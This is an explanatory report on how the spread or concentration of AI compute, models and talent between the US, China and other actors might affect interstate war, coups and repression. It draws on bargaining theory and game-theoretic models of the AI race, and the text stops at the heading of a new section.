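# How the Distribution of AI Capabilities Affects War and Political Violence

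## Who holds advanced AI capabilities, and what kinds of conflict could that affect?

The distribution of AI capabilities refers to how advanced artificial intelligence, and the means to build and run it, are divided among states, companies, institutions inside states and international bodies. As of late 2026, American companies build the strongest public models and own most of the world's AI computing power, Chinese companies are some months behind, and most countries have almost no AI hardware. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how the balance of power between states, and sudden changes in it, affect war. Researchers and governments now ask the same question about AI.

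The distribution of AI capabilities could affect violence both between and within states. A government that fears falling behind might attack a rival's AI project. A ruler whose AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials might need fewer people's consent to seize or keep power. The danger might fall if those who control AI shared their decisions with the people affected, or at least had their acceptance. Much of the debate contrasts concentration, in which a few actors hold AI capabilities, with diffusion, in which the capabilities spread to many.

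### What makes up an AI capability

An actor's AI capability is what it can do with AI. That depends on computing power (or "compute"), which comes from specialised chips in data centres; on models, the trained systems that run on those chips; on skilled people; and on adoption, meaning how well an army, government or economy uses the systems. A country can lead on one of these and trail badly on another. Which country looks ahead therefore depends on what one measures, as the American news outlet SAN notes in *The US is winning the AI race*.

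The table compares the two leading countries on a few common measures. The compute shares come from *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing collection by Epoch AI, a research group that counts chips and models. Most of the other figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today reported them in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

| Measure | United States | China | Figures from |
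|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Major AI models built in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Business Today |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | under a twentieth of that (disclosed) | Business Today |
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Business Today |
| Share of AI research papers in 2024 | 7.6% | 17.8% | Business Today |
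| New electricity capacity added in 2025 | 54 gigawatts | over 540 gigawatts | SAN |

Skilled people are hard to assign to a country. China leads if top AI researchers are counted by birthplace, but the United States leads if they are counted by employer. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Many of them work in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The flow of talent to the United States may be changing, though, as SAN reports a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

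Qian argues that China's advantages in electricity, data and scientific manpower matter little at the frontier of AI, because advanced chips are the scarce input and spare generating capacity cannot replace them. That seems right for the race to build the best model, but it is less clear for a long war, in which factories and electricity might matter more.

Adoption is the hardest part of AI capability to rank. China installs the most industrial robots, and Chinese models are popular with developers, but neither is strong evidence of how much China's armed forces use AI. Public information about military adoption consists mostly of isolated examples, which aren't enough to rank countries. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, mentions that the American company Anthropic's model Claude supported US military operations in Iran, and that China has a comprehensive plan, "military-civil fusion",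 to speed civilian technology to its armed forces.

### The distribution in 2026

Chips are the easiest part of AI capability to count, and America's share of new AI compute has grown. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter citing Epoch AI's estimates, puts it at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were less powerful. China's own chip industry is not closing the gap so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia.

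China's total AI computing power is uncertain because smugglers bring in chips and Chinese firms rent others abroad. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million by two separate methods, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million, including about a million in foreign clouds, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as a lower bound. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million, growing more than threefold a year. The uncertainty could itself be dangerous, because rivals who cannot measure each other's strength can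 misjudge it.

American and Chinese models are more closely matched. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's combined index of test results. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026, however, the Stanford index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7%.

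Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because they rely on different tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late 2026 the strongest public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the additions. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses an older version of an index that he keeps fixed so that scores stay comparable over time. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release matched an Anthropic model only 64 days older, according to the Japanese HeadTopics page *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

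Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this. According to the article, leading American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. But the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one, removes about half of that lead. On balance, the evidence best fits a Chinese lag of half a year or somewhat more, which could grow if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

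What AI would do in a conflict determines whether the half-year lead or the sixteenfold compute gap matters more. If the outcome depends on the quality of the best single system, half a year is a modest lead, at least while progress stays steady. If it depends on how many copies of a good system a country can run at once for research, cyber operations or logistics, compute is the better measure, and a sixteenfold gap is very large.

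#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models overlaps with the Chinese lag behind American models, but the first concerns what anyone can obtain and the second what a particular country can build. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October in cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

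These figures overstate how much a small group gains. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software nonprofit Mozilla describes a setup for serving it that needs 64 or more AI chips. A militia with a laptop could download the model but not run it. Smaller open models are less capable. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises Mozilla's finding that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

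#### Middle powers and everyone else

Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. They hope to find an advantage in part of the supply chain, such as energy or chips, or to gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it. Their share of the hardware is small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of world compute by 2031. Segal thinks middle powers may never catch up if development keeps requiring huge amounts of capital and energy, and if AI starts to speed up AI research.

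Taiwan barely figures in rankings of AI models, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A territory with little AI capability of its own can still host a part of the supply chain that both the United States and China need.

An Oxford University analysis found data centres capable of AI work in only 33 countries, and computing power suited to training advanced models in 24, the Croatian magazine Mreža reported in *Globalna AI računalna središta*. That leaves roughly 160 of the United Nations' 193 members without any such data centres. These countries may still use AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. But a country that rents its AI can lose it if a foreign company or government withdraws access.

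### Who the holders are

States own little of this hardware directly, which national shares don't show. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Segal, federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, around a hundredth of that year's private investment. America's lead is therefore held by firms under American law, and it is unclear how far Washington could direct them in a crisis.

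Within a state, it matters whether the army, the intelligence services, the police, the ministries, or the courts and parliament that are supposed to restrain them can use AI. Two countries with the same compute could differ completely in which of these institutions can use it. International bodies, the remaining kind of holder, have hardly any AI capability, and none has produced a frontier model.

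### The kinds of conflict at issue

Interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states, and researchers commonly set the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Attacks short of war include sabotage, cyberattacks and a single strike on a data centre. In a coup, people inside the state, often soldiers, illegally seize control of the government. In a civil war, a government fights an organised armed group that can fight back. Repression is a state's use of coercion against its own population. Terrorism is violence by non-state groups, usually against civilians, meant to frighten a wider public for political ends.

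The same distribution of AI could make one kind of conflict less likely and another more likely. If two or three organisations hold all the strongest systems, a terrorist group is less likely to get one, but whoever controls one of those organisations has more to gain by using its systems against domestic opponents. This is conjecture so far, but it suggests that whether concentration causes conflict depends on the kind of conflict.

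In arguments about war between states, parity means roughly equal power between rivals, and preponderance means one side's clear superiority. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. Power shifts can create a commitment problem: both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. The declining side may then consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent.

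Some writers expect AI to cause a very large shift, which would make this old problem more serious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual tasks, though sources differ on the threshold. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Either might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Nobody has such a lead now, and a gap of months between public models is weak evidence that anybody soon will. The main reason to expect one is that AI might accelerate its own development.

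### Inclusiveness and legitimacy

An institution is inclusive if the people or states affected by its decisions have a real share in making them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if those it governs believe it has the right to decide, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Inclusiveness and legitimacy can each exist without the other, though people often confuse them.

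Lebanon's political system is designed to be inclusive through power-sharing, meaning rules that guarantee rival groups a part in government, a veto, autonomy or protection from those in power. Parliament divides its seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and custom reserves the posts of president, prime minister and speaker for three different communities. Yet in October 2019, crowds from all of those communities protested to demand that the entire leadership resign, and many also wanted to end the sectarian system. By contrast, only cardinals under 80 may vote for a pope, which excludes well over a billion Catholics, yet nearly all of them accept the result.

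Inclusion and legitimacy could also occur separately in AI governance. Citizens might trust a national AI project that gives no say to the foreigners it affects. An international AI agency might include every government, yet the US and Chinese governments might have no confidence in it. If inclusion reduces conflict, it may do so by giving groups a way to protect their interests. If legitimacy reduces conflict, it may do so because people comply without being forced. Because these mechanisms are different, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

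### Two maps of possible futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) set out eight scenarios for a world with AGI. They define AGI as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. The scenarios differ in whether a single actor or several develop AGI, and in the geopolitical result.

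| Result | Decentralised development | Centralised development |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

A RAND newsletter item that Geopolitic.ro (2025) reposted summarises three scenarios. In "Cold War 2", decentralised AI development empowers America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", the United States is ahead of everyone else. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AI.

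The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised the scenarios. They chose scenarios for the size of their impact rather than their likelihood. They assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, and they warn that interviewing mainly AI experts may have skewed the results towards technical matters.

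Pavel and colleagues call centralisation "a crucial determinant" of the outcome, but their grid cannot establish that, because they designed it to include a good and a bad ending for the United States in both columns. The scenarios are still useful for testing assumptions, since anyone who thinks that a monopoly is safe, or that wide diffusion is, has to explain why the bad cases in that column won't happen. The grid also classifies outcomes by who gains power rather than by whether people fight, so a peaceful world and a violent one could appear in the same row.

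The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published on 30 July 2026, surveyed more than 350 foreign policy leaders around the world with knowledge of AI, security, law or related fields. Respondents predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated frontier AI capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be.

Most respondents were pessimistic about governance. More than 80% scored its coherence below 50, and the median score was 29. They were divided on capabilities. About 46% expected continued concentration, with two or three actors able to build frontier models, while 54% expected diffusion to dozens of states and non-state actors. Only 10% gave answers near the middle, between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a future that few respondents expected. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that respondents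 may disagree about whether models will keep improving at a predictable rate as they get larger, or may simply mean different things by diffusion, in which case some of the disagreement is only about terminology.

The survey also asked which events would change the forecasts. More than 60% of respondents said capabilities would become more concentrated if a frontier lab were nationalised, or if a serious accident affected national security or public safety. More than 65% thought a major open-source release would spread capabilities, and as many thought a coalition of countries in the Global South pooling compute would do so. Over 70% expected a binding international treaty to make governance more coherent, but respondents were more divided about its effect on capabilities, which 43% expected it to concentrate. Perhaps those 43% were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited the number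 of nuclear powers.

Of the respondents, 53% said that a conflict between the United States and China would lead to greater concentration of AI. If they are right, conflict can also change how AI is distributed, so researchers who find that wars and concentrated AI occur together will have to work out which came first.

### What can count as evidence

Nobody has traced a war to the distribution of AI capabilities. Armed forces have used AI in wars, as in Iran, but that does not show that the distribution of AI caused the fighting. Researchers can count chips and models to establish who has what and how fast that changes, but they have only indirect evidence on whether the distribution leads to violence. Statistical studies of past wars, coups and peace settlements cover many cases, but those cases involve armies, nuclear weapons and constitutions, so the lessons apply only as far as AI resembles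 those things. Researchers also use formal models to work out what rational rivals would do under stated assumptions. War games and surveys record what informed people choose or predict when they face no consequences for being wrong, and scenarios like RAND's are organised conjecture.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is one small example of how a country reacts to a rival's surprise gain in AI. The model briefly matched the best American system. Qian describes many Americans as still in shock from it, and people in Washington told Qian that they wanted tighter export controls to put the United States further ahead. No one used force, but R1 threatened nobody's survival, so the episode is a poor guide to what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

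## Why would a shift in AI capability between states lead to war?

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI has reason to be alarmed, but that doesn't explain why the two would go to war. The rival could offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, which would spare both sides the losses of fighting. Many political scientists treat war as a breakdown in bargaining, and the field was studying why such deals fail long before AI mattered to armies.

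### Why a deal usually exists

War destroys lives, money and equipment. Whatever division of territory or influence a war produces, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting.

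Unequal strength changes the terms of the deal, but a deal is still possible. A player with a 90% chance of winning would insist on at least $70, and the other would still do better by conceding that than by fighting. Similarly, a large gap in AI capability is not by itself a reason for war. Fearon argues that the absence of a world government isn't a reason either, unless one can say how it stops the two sides from reaching a bargain.

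Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a peaceful deal: they may have private information that they can't credibly share, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. He gives less weight to a third possibility, that some prizes can't be divided, which might apply to superintelligence because only one country can build it first. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two states could settle even an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to honour the result, so this too is a problem of trust.

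### Private information

Suppose both players in the $100 game are sure they would win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. Such overconfidence seems to explain many wars, but Fearon thinks the explanation is incomplete, because two rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. They hold back because each also wants a better deal. A weak state gains by seeming strong, and a strong state may lose its advantage by revealing it.

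Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It had no good way to tell the Russians this, because they would have dismissed a simple claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

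AI capability is probably at least as hard to demonstrate. Even estimates of China's computing power differ by the equivalent of well over a million chips. A government whose AI systems had found secret flaws in a rival's military networks could prove it only by revealing the flaws, which the rival would then fix. Governments can make a claim more believable by taking a risk that a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this can also make war more likely.

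Powell accepts all this but thinks private information explains too little, because in some wars better information would not have produced a deal. In most models based on private information, a government that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always concede that much rather than fight. Yet Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Fighters in long civil wars usually know each other's strength after a few years, but they keep fighting.

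### The commitment problem

A commitment problem can cause war even when both governments agree on who is stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. The declining state therefore has to choose between fighting now at good odds and accepting terms that will get worse.

The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because, as Fearon writes, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. Similarly, a government might attack a rival's AI project because it expected to lose every later dispute over trade, territory and allies, even if it didn't believe that the rival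 planned to attack anyone.

#### When peace can hold

Fearon and Powell both model this argument. The version here uses Fearon's order of moves and Powell's way of counting the losses from war.

Two states, one rising and one declining, divide a prize worth 1 every year. If they fight, the war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the winner takes all of what remains from that year on. Both states value next year's prize at δ times this year's. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p₀ and a war in any later year with a higher probability, p₁. Each year the rising state demands a share of the prize, and the declining state accepts or fights.

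A prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 10 if δ = 0.9. Fighting now is therefore worth this much to the declining state:

(1 − p₀)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with just what a war would be worth by then. So waiting is worth at most:

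1 + δ(1 − p₁)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

Peace can hold only if waiting is worth at least as much as fighting. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition:

**1 − δ ≥ (1 − d)[(1 − p₀) − δ(1 − p₁)]**

Suppose δ is 0.9 and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so *d* = 0.2. The left side is then 0.1. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year, the right side is 0.328, which is larger than the left, and the states fight. Dividing the right side by the left gives the transfer needed to keep the peace, which is 3.28 times this year's prize. The rising state cannot hand over more than the whole prize.

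If the same change instead takes ten years, in yearly steps of 0.04, the right side never exceeds 0.069, so peace holds. The declining state gets 69% of the prize in the first year and 40% in the tenth, after which its share drops to 8%. It ends up as weak as it would after the sudden jump, but the rising state has enough to compensate it along the way.

| Change in the rising state's chance of winning | Fraction destroyed by war | Right side (left side is 0.1) | Result |
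|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 in one year | 0.2 | 0.328 | War |
| 0.5 to 0.9 in ten yearly steps | 0.2 | at most 0.069 | Peace |
| 0.5 to 0.9 in one year | 0.8 | 0.082 | Peace |
| 0.1 to 0.5 in one year | 0.2 | 0.36 | War |
| 0.1 to 0.5 in one year | 0.8 | 0.09 | Peace |

If war destroys four-fifths of the prize, as a nuclear war might, a deal is barely possible even with the sudden jump, and the rising state has to give up 82% of the first year's prize to get it.

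The fourth row describes a leader whose rival is catching up, as the United States might be if China closed the gap in AI. Although the shift ends in parity, with neither side able to dominate the other, the leader has slightly more reason to fight than an equal that is about to fall behind, because the leader is giving up a better position.

#### How fragile the answer is

These numbers are illustrative, and some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. One assumption, from Fearon, is that the rising state makes every demand and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell gives that advantage to the declining state instead. With that change, all five results in the table stay the same, but the margins change a lot. The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 leads to war unless fighting would destroy at least about 76% of the prize under Fearon's order of moves, compared with 24%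 under Powell's.

Patience can also make war more likely, because the more a state cares about the future, the less this year's concessions count against a permanent loss. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the ten-year path also narrowly leads to war. In Powell's version, very patient states fight only if the change in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize (*d* = 0.2), a single shift has to be bigger than 25 percentage points, and if war destroys half or more, no shift is big enough.

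#### Two related dangers

Powell shows that the same arithmetic applies to first-strike advantages. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, no peaceful division is stable once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. AI-run cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's command systems in minutes might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars alone, since European leaders in 1914 had lived for years with the weapons that supposedly made striking first so attractive. He thinks these advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

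States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground on a border. Conceding them weakens a state and invites further demands. Advanced chips could be such a source of power in AI, because a leading state that sold them to calm a rival would also strengthen it. Fearon found that a series of small concessions need not end in war, because each changes the balance only slightly. Powell adds that fighting is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds of winning a good deal, by more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake.

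### What the model leaves out

The biggest gap in this explanation is how AI capability affects the chance of winning a war. The model takes the probabilities of winning, p₀ and p₁, as given, but nobody knows how much a half-year lead in AI models, or sixteen times as much computing power, would change them. Armies can take years to absorb new technology, so a country could lead on every AI benchmark and have almost the same chance of winning a war as before.

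The declining state in the model can only accept or fight, but real governments can also spy, restrict exports, find allies or speed up their own programmes, and any of these might reduce the shift before it happens. They could also negotiate over the shift, for instance by agreeing to limit how fast both sides build. Real wars also seldom give the winner everything permanently. If victory would bring only a modest gain that soon faded, a preventive war would be less tempting than it is in the model.

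Some factors the model omits could make war more likely. Powell notes that deterrence costs money every year, and that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. He also shows how a ruling faction can choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would strengthen the faction's hold on power. The model also leaves out irrational leaders and third countries.

### Which features of AI matter

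#### Size

A shift matters only if it is large relative to the damage a war would do. Better logistics or faster analysis of satellite images might change a state's chance of winning by a few percentage points. The worrying case is AI that speeds up its own development and gives one state weapons the other can't counter. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI won't make it possible to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. He reasons that such a state can add decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, and that an attacker could never test its plan. If that is right, war between nuclear powers will stay so destructive that even big shifts in AI capability leave room for a deal.

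#### Speed

The ten-year path in the example is peaceful because the states can adjust their bargain each year. If AI changes the balance in months while diplomats need years, many small shifts become one large shift before the states can renegotiate. The speed that matters is how fast power shifts between rivals, which can differ from how fast AI advances. If two countries advance quickly at the same rate, the balance between them doesn't change. But if one stays six months behind the other while progress doubles in speed, the gap in their capabilities also doubles.

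#### Durability

In the model, even a brief AI lead can give both states a motive for war. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning goes to 0.9 for one year and then returns to 0.5, with the other numbers as in the first example. During that year, war is worth 7.2 to the rising state, while peace is worth at most 6.4, even if it receives the whole prize that year. It therefore has a motive to strike before its advantage disappears, and the other state, seeing this, has a motive to strike first. In practice, the time needed to plan and win a war may prevent this, since a lead of a few months could be gone before anyone had used it.

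#### Visibility

A government will launch a preventive attack only if it believes that a shift is coming. If a rival's breakthrough is completely secret, the declining state won't attack over it, but it may misjudge their relative strength in the next crisis. Governments that have only rumours may act on a shift that isn't real. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI will determine whether they use force, whatever the technology can actually do.

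### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the collection's opening essay that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when states can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. AI progress is harder for inspectors to assess than missiles, which they can count, because most of it sits in private code and data. Kreps compares the situation with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

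She concludes that faster progress could be safer if rivals can observe it, since they would spend less time guessing. They could judge it from published test results, data centres' electricity use and the size of training runs. She also expects AGI to help, because leaders could use it to simulate how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. Rivals whose simulations broadly agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

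Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view in the next essay. He thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors who rush cut corners on safety and security. He writes that companies used to hold a finished model back for months but now often give outside testers days or weeks. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can step in, and about a state attacking to stop a rival from reaching a dangerous capability. He calls the second case pre-emptive war, though the usual term is preventive war. Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation in weeks.

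Kreps and Brundage are partly talking about different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Hurrying the race could perhaps bring some benefit if it might otherwise take 30 years, but it's hard to see what anyone would gain if it is nearly over.

Bargaining theory also suggests that Kreps has answered only half of the problem. Openness helps with private information, but it doesn't help a declining state that can see its rival's rise coming and can't trust the rival's promises. It may even help that state decide when to strike. Fearon points out that preventive war happens partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. The case for fast, visible progress therefore works only if rivals advance more or less together. If one of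 them is about to leap ahead, the model implies that slower change is safer, which supports Brundage.

### Models of the race

Other researchers have modelled the race to build advanced AI, in which states choose how fast to develop it. Most of these models don't include a decision to start a war, but they are relevant because racing affects how quickly power shifts, and a state that cannot trust its rival to slow down faces another commitment problem.

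#### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries, one of which will build AGI first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. If both go at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half.

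Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that the left side is 2. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whether or not the other does. Each then has an expected payoff of 5, but would have 6 if both held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

If *c* is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would get if both stayed at the baseline. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country whose rival is accelerating gets 3 if it joins in and only 1 if it doesn't. The outcome depends on what each country expects of the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification. Countries that can check each other's pace can settle on mutual restraint. In the first case, where *c* is 1, checking alone would achieve little, since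 each country would accelerate even if it knew that the other was holding back.

In a repeated version of the model, the two countries choose whether to race or hold back in each round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. This makes restraint easier to sustain, because each country can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. The threat works only if the countries can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI gets closer, since there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

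The RAND paper acknowledges that its model is simplified. The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs, that everyone knows them, and that a second country adds no risk when it starts to accelerate. The last assumption may understate the risk of joining a race.

#### Whether a bigger disaster would stop it

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even a large risk of disaster would not make countries slow down once an AGI race is under way. If a rival's failed AGI would ruin both countries, holding back gives no protection. The harm from a disaster then counts equally against waiting and deploying, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which countries deploy although they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

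The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model because, when the rival accelerates, both of a country's options include the cost *c*. The main difference between the two papers is that Abraham and colleagues look at countries deciding whether to race, while Tan looks at countries that are already racing. Tan's result also depends on second place being worth almost nothing and on a country's own restraint doing nothing to reduce the danger. If slowing down made a disaster even a little less likely, the size of the disaster would matter again.

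#### Adding sabotage and attack

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a competition in which the United States and China can harm each other directly. In the simplest game, they would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, so both do. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

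Sabotage gives the declining state an option between surrender and war, the only two choices in the bargaining model. If the state can easily slow its rival's progress, the shift in capability will be smaller and war may become unnecessary. But sabotage may also provoke retaliation, and it gives the victim a new reason to attack before it is sabotaged again.

#### When a leader or a laggard would pause

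In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a frontrunner and a laggard, whereas the other models treat the two countries as equal or nearly equal. They ask when each country would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a country that races moves faster but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Whether each country pauses depends on the gap between them, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how reliably a lead turns into victory.

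There are four possible results. Both countries pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. At intermediate levels of fear, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause. Or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to gain ground.

The paper's formulas show how much the gap matters. In a winner-takes-all race where a lead is a fairly reliable guide to who will win, two level countries both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each pauses regardless of what the other does only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, they need to trust each other to pause. If a lead is a less reliable guide, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, and pausing becomes much easier.

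If the frontrunner instead has an 88% chance of winning when both sides move at the same pace, it will pause whatever the laggard does once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will keep racing against a paused frontrunner until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. A clear lead therefore makes the leader more cautious but leaves the laggard tempted to overtake it. If only the leader pauses, the gap could narrow quickly and produce the kind of power shift that can lead to war in the bargaining model.

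Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people are taking the risk more seriously. They cite statements by leading researchers, American polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence is rather indirect, and we can infer little from an American poll about what leaders in Washington or Beijing would do if they thought they were about to win or lose. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

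## Is peace safer under a balance of power or under one dominant state?

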